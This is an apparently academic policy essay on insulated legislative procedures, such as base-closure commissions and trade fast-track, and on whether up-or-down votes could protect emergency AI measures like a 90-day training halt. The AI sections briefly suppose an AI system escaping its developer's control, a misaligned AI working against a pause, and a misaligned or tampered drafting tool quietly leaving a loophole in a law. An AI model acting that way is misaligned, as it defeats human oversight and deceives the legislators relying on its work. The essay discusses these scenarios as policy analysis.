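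Lobbying has also moved toward the President since fast-track expired. Lobbying spending on tariffs and other trade issues reached a record $908 million in the first half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *K Street Windfall Mounts as Firms Navigate Tariffs* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Companies Strategize Over Trump-Focused Approach to Lobbying* reports that companies often tailor their message to Trump because Congress plays a small part in trade policy. New tariffs would have increased lobbying under any procedure, but companies are directing it at the President, who can change the tariffs.

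### How House Democrats changed the USMCA

Legislators can also influence a draft if the drafter needs their votes. House Democrats won changes to the USMCA after it was signed, when the advisory committees had already given their advice. Democrats had controlled the House since January 2019, and if Trump submitted the bill too early, they could defeat it or suspend the fast-track deadlines, as the House had done with the Colombia agreement.

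Smith says the changes to the labor and environmental rules were significant, and Smith's think tank, which favors free trade, disliked them. In the setter model, a drafter has to offer a majority something it prefers to no agreement. The Democrats in the private talks could tell the administration what a majority would accept.

Their success also shows why access to the drafter matters. Members outside the talks could not amend the result, and Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, complained that the committees had skipped the usual mock markup. "If we aren't going to follow our own rules," he said, future agreements would be harder to pass. Smith recommends making mock markups mandatory. This would let more members comment in public, but a president who already had enough votes could still ignore them.

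### Safeguards for the drafters

Congress restricted court review and exempted the base-closure commissions from the ordinary procedural rules for federal agencies, including public comment on proposals. It gave them narrower safeguards instead.

One approach was to fix the criteria in advance. Under the 1977 law, the Pentagon had to justify closing a base. With fixed criteria, a town that wanted to keep its base had to show that it met them better than other bases did. The 1988 commission's charter listed nine criteria, including military readiness, cost and the effect on the local economy. A long list leaves room for special pleading, so it helps to rank the criteria, as Congress did for the 2005 round by putting military value first. The 2015 trade law gave negotiators 37 overall and principal objectives, enough to justify almost any clause.

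Congress also required open hearings and an independent GAO review of the commission's data and findings. These safeguards let towns correct mistakes, which is a useful kind of lobbying. A local official may know that the Pentagon has miscounted a base's hangars. But poor data from the services limits what auditors can do, and a wealthy city can afford more experts to challenge the figures than a small town can.

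Publishing a draft is riskier. The 1993 leak gave politicians a week to save particular bases, but without it the public might never have learned that the Pentagon had removed them from the list. A better rule would be to keep drafts confidential until the list is final, then publish the earlier versions with the reason for each change, so that officials know they will have to explain any late favor.

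Trade talks are different because the other government sees the American proposals, so secrecy is hard to defend as a way of keeping the text from that government. Warren's letter suggests publishing draft texts so that everyone can comment, not just the advisers. But publication could show countries outside the talks what the United States has conceded, and make it harder for negotiators to compromise.

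Limits on private contact are harder to enforce. Under the 1988 law, no more than half of the commission's professional staff could have worked for the Pentagon in the previous year. That reduced the department's influence but did not stop towns from later hiring former commissioners. A waiting period before commissioners could lobby and a public record of their meetings would address this more directly. In trade, the record would also have to cover contacts that officials start. Public Citizen, which campaigned against fast-track, reports that trade officials asked technology industry groups for position papers to use against foreign digital regulations.

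A short deadline gives lobbyists less time to organize. The first commission had to report 68 days after the base-closure law took effect. Kehl thought this was too little time for interest groups to pressure legislators and commissioners. He found that the groups learned how the process worked and became more active in later, longer rounds. This fits the leak in 1993 and the large budgets in 1995 and 2005.

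The first round was probably the least lobbied, but speed may not have been the main reason. Towns had never faced a closure commission, and many of the bases were easy to give up. The commission had also worked since May, so it had about eight months to prepare its list. A procedure that copied only the 68 days would leave little time for hearings or an audit, and the drafters might have to rely even more on whoever already had the data.

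## The democratic case against insulated procedures

Kenneth Mayer thought the base-closure commissions produced overwhelmingly good results, but in his Cato Institute article he complained that a largely unaccountable body had made decisions "in a political vacuum, without local representation." He wrote that people would have called so much delegation on other subjects an abdication of responsibility.

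Critics of insulated procedures have at least three worries. The first is that a package binds people without their consent, because their representatives could not shape it. The second is that without amendments and delay, nobody may notice the drafter's mistakes in time to fix them. The third is that people who lose without having had a real say may turn against the institution.

### Who has agreed to a package

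The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron bases the authority of laws on how legislatures make them. Citizens disagree reasonably about what justice requires, so a government cannot justify a decision just by insisting it is right. In Waldron's view, the decision has to come from a majority process that is deliberative and fair to all citizens. Estlund calls this position "fair proceduralism" in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*. An up-or-down vote keeps majority rule but gives up much of the deliberation. A member whose town is on a closure list can vote to reject the list, but cannot propose closing a different base and try to persuade colleagues.

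In *Representative Lawmaking*, Waldron does not think every citizen must agree to a law. Medical treatment requires each patient's own consent, but laws are general, so a representative can speak for a district or for people with a shared interest. On this view, a town that lost its base after its representative had argued for an alternative would have little to complain about, even though it never agreed to the closure.

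He also thinks the public should know where its laws come from. The base-closure commissions did well on this point because everyone knew they chose which bases to close. Trade agreements do worse, since a voter could easily assume they only set tariffs and never learn that one had lengthened drug patents. Tucker and Wallach call fast-track a Trojan horse for this reason.

Schoenbrod, a critic of delegation, is more concerned with who answers for a law. The Constitution lets one-fifth of the members present demand a published record of how everyone voted. In *Consent of the Governed*, Schoenbrod (2020) treats this as part of the bargain with voters, who can withhold consent by removing the legislators responsible. Under silent approval, no member has to vote for a closure. Fast-track ends in a recorded vote, and Schoenbrod's remedy for delegation closely resembles it. In the Cato Institute's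 *Restoring Representative Government*, he proposes that agencies send their major rules to Congress, which would have to vote each one up or down by a short deadline. A 1995 bill would have required this for all rules, but many members did not want the responsibility and there were too many rules to vote on.

So Waldron's argument counts mainly against the ban on amendments, while Schoenbrod's counts mainly against the lack of a vote. A procedure can be open to one objection without being open to the other.

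Defenders usually reply to both that the legislature consented when it openly chose the procedure. Posner and Vermeule similarly argue that voters can hold Congress accountable for the rules agencies make. Schoenbrod answers that voters seldom trace a rule back to the vote that authorized it, and that they shouldn't have to, because representatives owe them an explanation. His example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which first passed the Senate 73 to 0 and the House 375 to 1 because, he says, it left the unpopular choices to an agency. The early votes for the base-closure commission and for fast-track were nearly as lopsided. Such margins can show either broad consent or that members had not yet decided anything painful.

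The reply is most convincing when those voting knew what they were agreeing to, as they did for base closures in 1988. Members who voted for fast-track in 1974 had less warning. According to Tucker and Wallach, the Nixon administration had assured Congress that it would negotiate only on matters closely related to trade, a description that hardly fits the visa rules of 2003. The complaint is weaker against the 2002 renewal, because Congress had by then seen how much a trade agreement could contain.

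American courts are unlikely to settle the matter soon. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission decide how much telephone companies must pay into a subsidy fund. Schoenbrod (2025) nevertheless thinks the decision prepares the way for limits on delegation. He has never been very worried about base closures. Mayer notes that Schoenbrod's 1993 book said only that the base-closure commission let Congress shift the blame.

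### When democracies leave decisions to outsiders

Much of the defense of insulated bodies comes from arguments about the European Union. In *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'*, Moravcsik argues that critics compare the union with an ideal democracy when they should compare it with real ones. He says its institutions have narrow mandates, limited money and many internal checks. They look unusually insulated, he argues, because they handle work such as central banking and economic diplomacy, which national democracies also tend to keep away from elections. Critics answer that checks are not enough, because voters also need a contest between rival leaders and programs. That answer has less force against a base-closure commission, since voters continued to elect Congress and the president while it operated.

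The political scientist Giandomenico Majone thought that experts could legitimately decide questions where a good answer leaves everybody better off, but that only a majority should decide to take from some people to give to others.

The ten-district example shows that whether a closure list passes Majone's test can depend on compensation. Closing all ten bases moves every district from −3 to 0, so by that test a commission could decide it. Closing six moves four districts from −3 to 3 and the other six from −3 to −4, which is redistribution. But if each of the four winners paid 1.5 into a fund for the losers, the fund would hold 6, enough to bring all six losers back to −3. Each winner would still be 4.5 better off than before, so the smaller list would pass too.

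Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out fuller conditions in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). Roughly, a legislature should delegate to unelected officials only if it can state a clear goal, the public's preferences about that goal are settled, and elected politicians would struggle to stick to the policy themselves. It should not leave officials to make big choices about values or about who gets what. Base closures meet most of these conditions, though the last is in doubt because the commission chose which towns would lose. A trade agreement that only cuts tariffs might qualify too, but not one that also sets patent terms and visa numbers, although the legislature at least votes on it.

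### What an up-or-down vote fails to catch

Political theorists have two explanations of why a large legislature might know more than a small committee. One is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If three people each have a 60 percent chance of judging a question correctly, and judge independently, a majority of them will be right about 65 percent of the time. With 101 people, the figure is about 98 percent. Waldron doubts that this is why we want large assemblies, and points out that Condorcet himself expected the average member's judgment to get worse as an assembly grew. Once members are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right.

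Waldron prefers Aristotle's comparison with a shared meal, which can be better than a meal one person provides because everybody brings something different. A member from a farming district knows things about farming that a drafter in the capital may not. Waldron writes that information about how a law will affect people does not reach the legislature "automatically or by magic."

A ban on amendments preserves Condorcet's advantage, because his theorem is about yes-or-no votes. It mostly removes Aristotle's unless members can reach the drafter beforehand, since once they see the package they can only accept or reject it.

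Finding a mistake does little good if nobody can correct it. Suppose a package is worth 100 to the country, but one faulty clause reduces that to 70. If the package can't be amended, members who spot the fault will still vote yes, because 70 is better than nothing. A package of 20 clauses, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a serious fault, has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one. The 2005 base-closure round went ahead with 30 recommendations that the commission itself expected to lose money over 20 years. Some may have had good military reasons, but Congress could not vote on each one separately.

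Tucker and Wallach report that when Congress debated the WTO agreements in 1994, only one senator was willing to say he had read the text and to answer simple questions about it. The anecdote comes from opponents of fast-track votes, and members often vote on long ordinary bills without reading them. Still, an up-or-down vote could make this problem worse, because a member who cannot change a clause has less reason to study it.

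A bill can also get less scrutiny even when legislators are free to amend it. New Zealand's parliament has no second chamber, and the government can use a procedure called urgency to hurry a bill through. In a lecture on the practice, *Parliamentary Recklessness* (2008), Waldron argued that careful procedure makes better laws and keeps the public's trust.

Defenders of closed rules answer that a drafter who expects to keep control of a bill has more reason to study the subject. They can also point to the tariff law of 1930. Congress worked on it for more than a year, and the Senate made over a thousand amendments. The law raised tariffs steeply, and other countries retaliated. Many groups had contributed to it, but most were industries asking for protection. Waldron would want consumers and exporters to take part as well, but an open procedure cannot guarantee that they will.

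Schoenbrod's example suggests the opposite. President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025 without a vote in Congress, then changed course several times within weeks when his economic assumptions proved wrong. Schoenbrod thinks a debate would have helped the country "look before it leaps." It probably would have, but skipping debate does the most damage when a mistake is hard to undo, and Congress could not have reversed itself nearly as fast as Trump did.

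### Do the losers turn against the system?

Waldron wants institutions whose decisions even the losers can accept "with good grace," according to *The Dignity of Legislation*, a review of his work in the London Review of Books. Schoenbrod believes that the American government has already lost much of its public support because of delegation. About three-quarters of voters trusted the federal government to do the right thing most of the time in 1964, compared with a third in 1980 and a sixth in 2019. But most of that fall came before 1980, in the years of the Vietnam War and Watergate, and a national trend with so many possible causes is very weak evidence about the effect of delegation.

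Some political scientists also blame insulated bodies for the rise of populist parties. Voigt, in *Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, discusses the evidence for this claim and warns against treating all such bodies alike. Trade is the obvious case to examine, because fast-track procedures insulated trade policy, and voters in some places that lost jobs to imports later changed how they voted.

In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), the economists David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi compared parts of the United States that faced more and less competition from Chinese imports. The more exposed places moved toward Republican candidates for president. In House elections, exposed districts with white majorities became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while exposed majority-minority districts became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Italo Colantone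 and Piero Stanig found that in 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007, regions hit harder by Chinese imports gave more support to nationalist and radical-right parties.

These studies are good evidence that people reacted to economic losses, but they can't show a reaction to procedure, because they compare places that were under the same procedure and differed in what they lost. Congress also didn't use fast-track for its main decision about Chinese imports. In 2000 it passed an ordinary bill to make permanent the low tariffs that China had been getting year by year. Senators offered amendments, voted them down and passed the bill 83 to 15, but this ordinary procedure did not prevent the backlash.

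NAFTA is a better test because Congress approved it under fast-track. Jiwon Choi, Ilyana Kuziemko, Ebonya Washington and Gavin Wright found that counties whose industries were vulnerable to NAFTA lost many jobs compared with other counties. These counties had usually voted Democratic, but by 2000 they were voting mostly Republican in House elections. In surveys that followed the same people from 1992 to 1994, opponents of free trade were already moving toward the Republicans while Congress was debating the agreement, before most of the job losses. So some voters were reacting to the policy or to the party that adopted it, as well as to their own losses. But they might have reacted the same way if Congress had been free to amend NAFTA, and the agreement with Jordan is too small to serve as a comparison.

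The French survey experiments on Article 49.3 come closer, because they could vary the procedure alone. But the penalty was moderate, and disapproving of a prime minister is much milder than giving up on the political system. The mass protests over the 2023 pension reform began before the government used the procedure, so they were partly about the higher retirement age.

### Fair procedures and unwelcome results

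Psychologists have long argued that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they think the procedure was fair. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students had to meet a work target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, others only afterward, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke when it was too late rated it fairer than those who never spoke. Representative Tejeda's "primal scream" after San Antonio lost its base may likewise have done more good than he supposed, by making the procedure seem fairer.

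People can think a procedure fair and still not accept its result. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues used many survey and field experiments to test directly whether fair procedures lead people to accept decisions. They found that fair procedures helped, but that whether people liked the decision mattered far more, and concluded that democratic governments can gain little acceptance by improving their procedures. In an earlier experiment in Swedish schools, Esaiasson and two colleagues found that students thought a decision more legitimate if they had personally taken part in it. Lifting a ban on amendments would not give ordinary citizens that experience, because only legislators can offer them.

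Many Americans also like the idea of neutral decision-makers. In a 1998 survey for their book *Stealth Democracy*, John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse found that 31 percent agreed that government would run better if it left decisions to independent experts instead of politicians or the people, and 86 percent wanted elected officials to stop talking and take action. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that most people do not want to be more involved in politics and mainly want to be sure that whoever decides is not out for personal gain.

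Michael Neblo and colleagues disputed part of this in 2010. They found that many people would take part in political discussion given a good opportunity, and that those most frustrated with ordinary politics were often the keenest. Support for experts, which at 31 percent is well short of a majority, may therefore reflect dissatisfaction with politicians more than a settled preference for being left out.

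The history of base closures fits Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's argument fairly well. Mayer says most people thought the commissions had done their job fairly until 1995. He finds it ironic that the process broke down because a president interfered with it, rather than because it was too independent, as critics might have expected.

On this evidence, the stability objection is the weakest of the three. People react strongly to losing a job and less strongly to how the decision was made. However, nobody has studied what happens when a country insulates one painful decision after another.

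### Designing for each objection

To meet the consent objection, Congress would have to limit what a package can contain. It could list the permitted subjects in the law that creates the procedure and let the authority expire after a few years, so that new members have to vote on whether to renew it. Public hearings would have to come before the package is drafted, while representatives of the places at risk can still argue about the criteria. Any question of values would need a recorded vote to approve it, and preferably a separate bill. In trade, separate bills would revive foreign governments' old worry that Congress might accept only part of an agreement.

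Answering the knowledge objection requires a way to correct mistakes after outsiders have read the draft. Members could send the package back once with a list of faults, without having the power to amend it themselves. The drafter could fix the faults and explain any it left alone. A member could then report an error in the data on a base but could not strike the base from the list. The drafter would have to be willing to admit mistakes, and a rule cannot ensure that.

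If the goal is stability, the research suggests compensating the people who lose before adding more opportunities to speak. Compensation could mean retraining workers or giving a closed base's land to the town. Hearings cost little and are worth holding anyway. The base closures also suggest that the procedure should prevent the executive from rearranging the result after the vote.

A later chance to revise the package would help with all three objections, but it weakens the commitment that made the package possible. Mayer warns that if Congress can revisit an agent's decisions, it returns to the position that led it to delegate. How much this matters depends on whether the decision is reversible. For urgent rules, Schoenbrod would let the President put a measure into effect at once, but it would lapse unless both chambers approved it by a deadline. That could work for a regulation, but it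 would be a poor way to close a shipyard, because the workers might have left for other jobs by the time Congress voted.

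## Whether an up-or-down vote would protect emergency AI measures

A temporary halt to training an AI model is one of the better candidates for an insulated procedure because Congress could undo a mistake. A company can resume training far more easily than the Navy can reopen a shipyard.

Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control, and most members of Congress want to pause similar training runs (the long computations that produce new models) for 90 days. Opponents who could not defeat the pause directly might split its supporters with amendments about jobs, political speech, state powers or competition with China. These opponents could be companies with money at stake, people who sincerely object or, more speculatively, a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend). An up-or-down vote would rule out the amendments, but the pause could still fail in other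 ways.

### What AI adds to an old tactic

A bill's supporters can defeat a wedge amendment by voting against it, as long as they can explain that vote to their constituents. Persuasive AI might make that harder. An opponent could use it to find the issue that most divides the supporters, then argue about that issue with voters in each district.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, tested 19 AI models in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

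These results show that a conversation with AI can change what people say about political issues, but not that AI can defeat a bill. In a real campaign both sides would have the same tools, and many voters would ignore them. There is no known case of an AI system, or anyone using one, killing a bill with a wedge amendment. It is still reasonable to think that the tactic will come to take less money and work.

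### The moratorium that 99 senators removed

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a large budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with the Vice President breaking the tie.

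Under a no-amendment rule, the moratorium might well have become law, because a senator who cared mainly about the bill's tax cuts would have had to accept the moratorium or lose them. But a single extra defection would have defeated the whole bill. The 99 votes to remove the moratorium also overstate opposition to the idea, since even Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed it, voted for removal after a compromise collapsed.

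The episode complicates the case for insulating an emergency halt from amendments, because a ban on amendments protects whatever the drafter includes. A rule that kept a halt intact could also have kept the moratorium intact. In this case, the amendment that removed the moratorium did not kill the bill.

### Where supporters of AI rules disagree

The fight over state AI laws continued, and it has become the most clearly divisive issue in AI policy. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and hire independent auditors. It would also have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" AI development.

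Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed it because it would have overridden too many state laws. He thought most AI safety advocates and some child-safety groups would support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the state rules it duplicated.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. In November, Trahan proposed changing it to keep stronger state laws in force. Obernolte has not signed on to her changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

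The same split appeared at a conference in December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the head of a technology trade group, a privacy advocate and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, agreed that AI needs more oversight but disagreed about how much power to leave to the states. Fiefia said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

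Obernolte accepted federal rules on the condition that the bill override state laws, much as city members supported irrigation in exchange for buses. The override was therefore part of the bargain, not something an opponent slipped into the bill. A ban on amendments could have protected that bargain on the House floor, but it began to break down before it got there.

China is a less predictable wedge issue. The leaders of both parties in the House support adding limits on chip exports to this year's defense bill, but rivalry with China would probably divide them over a halt. Whether a halt would let China catch up is relevant to whether the halt is a good idea, so a member who changes sides over that question is judging the halt on its merits.

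### Five premises

The argument for an up-or-down vote on an emergency AI measure needs all of these to be true:

1. A majority supports the measure as a whole.
2. Amendments would otherwise break that majority.
3. Congress will hold the vote.
4. The drafters are trustworthy.
5. Companies and the executive branch will obey the result.

If each of the five premises independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, all five would be true about 33 percent of the time. This is the chance that the measure passes only because of the procedure. Its overall chance of passing could be higher, because it might pass under ordinary rules if the second premise is false.

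### Support for a particular plan

Voters are worried about AI. In an exit poll for the 2026 midterm elections, 56 percent said AI played a large part in how they voted for Congress. More than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers also passed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But many voters were thinking about electricity bills, water and noise, and would not necessarily support a halt to AI training.

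Members of Congress have proposed different emergency powers over AI. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk." The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until Congress had created a new safety agency.

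If 60 members out of 100 want to act, but any given plan puts off 15 of them, every plan fails 45 to 55. Banning amendments would not help, because each plan lacks a majority even before anyone amends it. A visible disaster might persuade the 15 to accept a plan. It would then be much safer to assume that a majority would back it, though ordinary procedure would also be more likely to work.

### A bill that lost votes for lack of amendments

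The Senate came close to testing the second premise in November 2026. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act speeds up federal approval of energy projects and makes large data centers pay more of the cost of supplying their power. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate from one sponsor's office that the data-center rules could bring in about $55 billion for transmission lines over ten years, about $35 billion more than current policy.

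The Senate voted 70 to 27 to advance the permitting reform bill and 69 to 27 to adopt a set of negotiated changes. A deal to vote on more amendments then collapsed when Oregon's two senators objected, and the bill passed by only 62 to 33. The lost amendments would have addressed tribes' concerns about historic sites and landowners' concerns about power lines, and narrowed an exemption from the data-center rules. According to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026), the unresolved issues helped turn some senators who favor permitting reform against the bill.

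Twenty-one Democrats had voted to advance the bill, and 15 voted to pass it. Some of the others may never have intended to vote for passage, because a senator can vote to debate or improve a bill without supporting the final version. So the drop is only moderate evidence that the missing amendments mattered. But it counts against the worry about wedges, and it fits the finding that killer amendments have caused very few defeats in the House.

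The bill also shows how much party leaders can insulate legislation without a special procedure. They released a 494-page rewrite on a Saturday and held the first vote on it the following Monday, with no public hearings, according to Popular Information's *Fossil fuels get guarantees. Renewables get promises*. In December the House passed the Senate's text unchanged, 249 to 176 (Mother Jones, *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill*, 2026).

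Most AI bills never reach the stage where they could be amended. In September 2026, despite warnings that AI threatened human existence, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly have passed before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). A deadline for a vote would have helped the stronger bills more than a ban on amendments.

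### Getting to the vote

A deadline for a vote works only if the chamber is willing to keep it. House leaders showed in 2025 that a majority can declare that days do not count toward a deadline. Members who feared a vote on halting AI could do the same, and voters would have trouble working out what had happened.

The President can also veto the result. The energy bill got 62 votes in the Senate and 249 in the House, in each case less than the two-thirds of those voting needed to override a veto, so this broadly bipartisan bill would have failed if President Trump had opposed it. From January Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the number needed to end a filibuster and 11 short of a two-thirds majority. Silent approval would get around a filibuster, but in the form Congress has used, a package still takes effect only if the President approves it.

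Congress would also have to create the procedure before the emergency, by passing an ordinary bill that opponents could amend or delay. This was easier for base closures because most members did not know whether their districts would lose a base. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) counts roughly five companies at the frontier of AI development. These companies could guess from the bill's first draft that a halt would apply to them, so they would have strong reason to fight the procedure itself.

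### The drafters and their software

A commission on AI would need people who understand how companies train and test models, and most of them work for those companies or used to. Khan examined a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Under it, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate new models using methods it developed with the companies being evaluated. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever appears before it with the most technical skill.

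Having an official write the list does not ensure that both parties will trust it. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his department's decisions on chip exports. Whatever the investigation finds, many Democrats would not trust a list he wrote.

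A newer problem is that the drafters' own software could sway them. Staff might use AI to summarize evidence, compare options and write clauses. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Participants given an AI writing assistant that favored one side leaned toward that side, both in their writing and in a survey afterwards. Lawyers who check one another's drafts should be harder to sway than people writing a short post on a casual subject, but they would be using the software for much longer.

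A small omission could undermine an emergency package. Suppose the package halts any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the size at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to apply. A company planning a run of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> could split it into two stages of 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> and carry on, unless the text requires the stages to be added together. A drafting tool could leave out that requirement because someone had tampered with it, because it was misaligned, or by ordinary mistake. If members could amend the package, one of them might notice the omission and add the requirement, but under a closed rule they could only pass the package with the gap or reject it and lose the halt.

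A dozen drafters are easier to protect than 535 members of Congress and their staffs. The drafters could use AI tools from at least two companies, record what each tool suggested, and ask people who had used none of the tools to look for loopholes in the text. A further rule could bar companies from supplying tools for drafting their own restrictions, but with only about five leading developers, it might exclude all the best tools.

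### Whether anyone would obey

The executive branch has already stopped one company from offering one model. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock calls the legal basis questionable and argues that without legislation the government will keep improvising.

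A halt would be easier to defend in court if Congress voted for it, but companies could still sue. In March a federal judge temporarily sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk. A halt to training would be harder to check than the withdrawal of a public product, because a company can train a model without showing it to anyone. The package would have to give officials the power to inspect data centers or their records.

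The executive might not enforce the halt either. In 1995 President Clinton accepted the base-closure list and then arranged to keep most of the jobs at two of the bases. A president who disliked a halt could similarly sign it and then define "training" narrowly.

### AI commissions that can only advise

No one seems to have published a proposal for an AI commission with powers like those of the base-closure commissions. Existing proposals would create advisory bodies. The National AI Commission Act, introduced in 2023 by two Democrats and a Republican, would have had experts from government and industry recommend how to oversee AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Bill to Create National Commission on AI Policy*.

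The main current proposal is the Economy of the Future Commission Act, on AI and work. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced the House version in April 2026, according to Obernolte's office (*Rep. Obernolte, Rep. Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers*, 2026). FedScoop reported that ten lawmakers would choose the other members. Under the U.S. Senate's text, *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), party leaders would instead appoint all ten voting members, only four of whom would be members of Congress, and four deputy cabinet secretaries would be nonvoting members.

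The commission would send its recommendations to committees, which could ignore them. Its 13-month timetable would make it of little use in an emergency. Its safeguards would also be too weak for a body with real power. Members could not have a financial interest in the commission's work, but the commission could accept donated goods and services, though not money. An AI company could donate the software that the staff used to write the recommendations. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Economy of the Future Commission Act Section-by-Section* confirms that the federal open-records law would not apply. Google, IBM and Workday support the bill, but their support is not very alarming for an advisory body on job training.

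### Conditions for a closed package

Base closures suited a commission because the question was narrow and members of Congress agreed on the goal. By the early 1990s, according to Mayer's Cato Institute article, members had proposed copying the model for Medicare, campaign finance, farm offices and Amtrak stations. None of these efforts had produced significant results by 1999.

That record and the history of other packages suggest five conditions. Members should agree on the goal. The package should consist of separable items, so that one bad item does not spoil the rest. The conflict should be mostly about who bears the burden, and much less about values. Both parties should trust the drafters. Finally, the country should be able to live with the default, which is what happens if nobody votes. If that outcome is too frightening, the drafter can demand almost anything.

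The table applies these conditions to three hypothetical measures. The first is a 90-day halt to training runs above a certain size. The second is a list of data centers that must lend the government part of their computing capacity for two months after a large cyberattack, to help find and fix weaknesses in essential software. The third is a permanent law requiring a license to develop advanced AI.

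| | 90-day halt | Computing list | Licensing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal | Only if the danger is visible | Likely after an attack | No |
| Separable items | Partly, since exempting one company angers its rivals | Yes | No |
| Conflict mostly over who pays | Partly | Yes | No |
| Trusted drafters | Hard to find | Easier, with published criteria | Hard to find |
| Tolerable default | Yes, if the halt expires | Yes, with compensation | No |
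| Silent approval | For the first 90 days | Suitable | Unsuitable |
| Guaranteed vote without amendments | For an extension | Workable but slower | Unsuitable |

An up-or-down vote suits the computing list best, because each state is tempted to exempt its own data center, as it would be with its own military base. Suppose ten states each have one data center. A state loses 4 by lending its center's capacity, and every state gains 0.5 from the safer software that results. If all ten centers take part, each state gains 5 and loses 4, for a net gain of 1. But six states could form a majority and exempt their own centers. Each of the six would then gain 2 from the remaining four centers and lose nothing, while the other four states would gain 2 and lose 4. Before anyone knows which states will form the majority, each can expect 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 from such a deal, so they should all prefer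 a package that exempts nobody and gives each of them 1.

Silent approval would suit the computing list because the work is urgent and two months is short. A guaranteed vote would be safer if members suspected the drafters of favoring some companies, but it would take longer and give companies a vote to lobby against. Real data centers are less evenly spread than those in the example, so members from states with many of them would expect their states to bear more of the burden. Paying the owners would reduce their resistance.

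For the halt, the two devices could be used in sequence. The drafters' order would take effect at once if the President approved it, and it would end after 90 days unless both chambers voted to extend it. A president could use the first stage against a company he disliked, and even if most of Congress objected, he would need only a little more than a third of one chamber to keep the order in force. The expiry date limits that damage, but it also lets a House majority end a necessary halt by canceling the vote on extending it. The choice therefore depends on whether Congress is more worried about a president misusing a halt or about a necessary halt ending too soon.

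A licensing law fails almost every test for an up-or-down vote. People disagree about who should be allowed to build advanced AI, whether licenses would restrict speech, and what to leave to the states. Khan also found that the central terms are not ready. OpenAI's framework relies on "severe risk" without defining it, and there are no agreed methods for measuring a loss of control. If a single package overrode state laws immediately and left an agency to write the federal rules, there could be years with neither in force. A member of Congress could prevent that gap with an amendment keeping the state laws until the federal rules are working, which is a good reason to allow amendments.

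Silent approval would be even worse, because a commission's draft could become permanent law for a whole industry without a vote in either chamber. Congress could set a deadline for the final vote on a licensing bill and still let members amend it before then.

### Approval through ordinary legislation

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes protecting the public when the government itself uses AI by changing the default, without restricting amendments. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse illegal orders, but the government could build AI systems that never refuse, and a few of them could do the work of whole departments.

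Under his proposal, Congress would first ban the government from using AI in areas where it is easy to abuse, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military operations. The ban would exempt testing and safer categories, such as single-purpose systems. A president who wanted to use AI in a banned area would send Congress a detailed plan covering the system, its test results, who could operate it and for what purposes. Members could then add conditions, such as an expiry date or reporting requirements. The use would become legal only if Congress passed an ordinary bill. Officials who deliberately ignored the ban could face criminal penalties.

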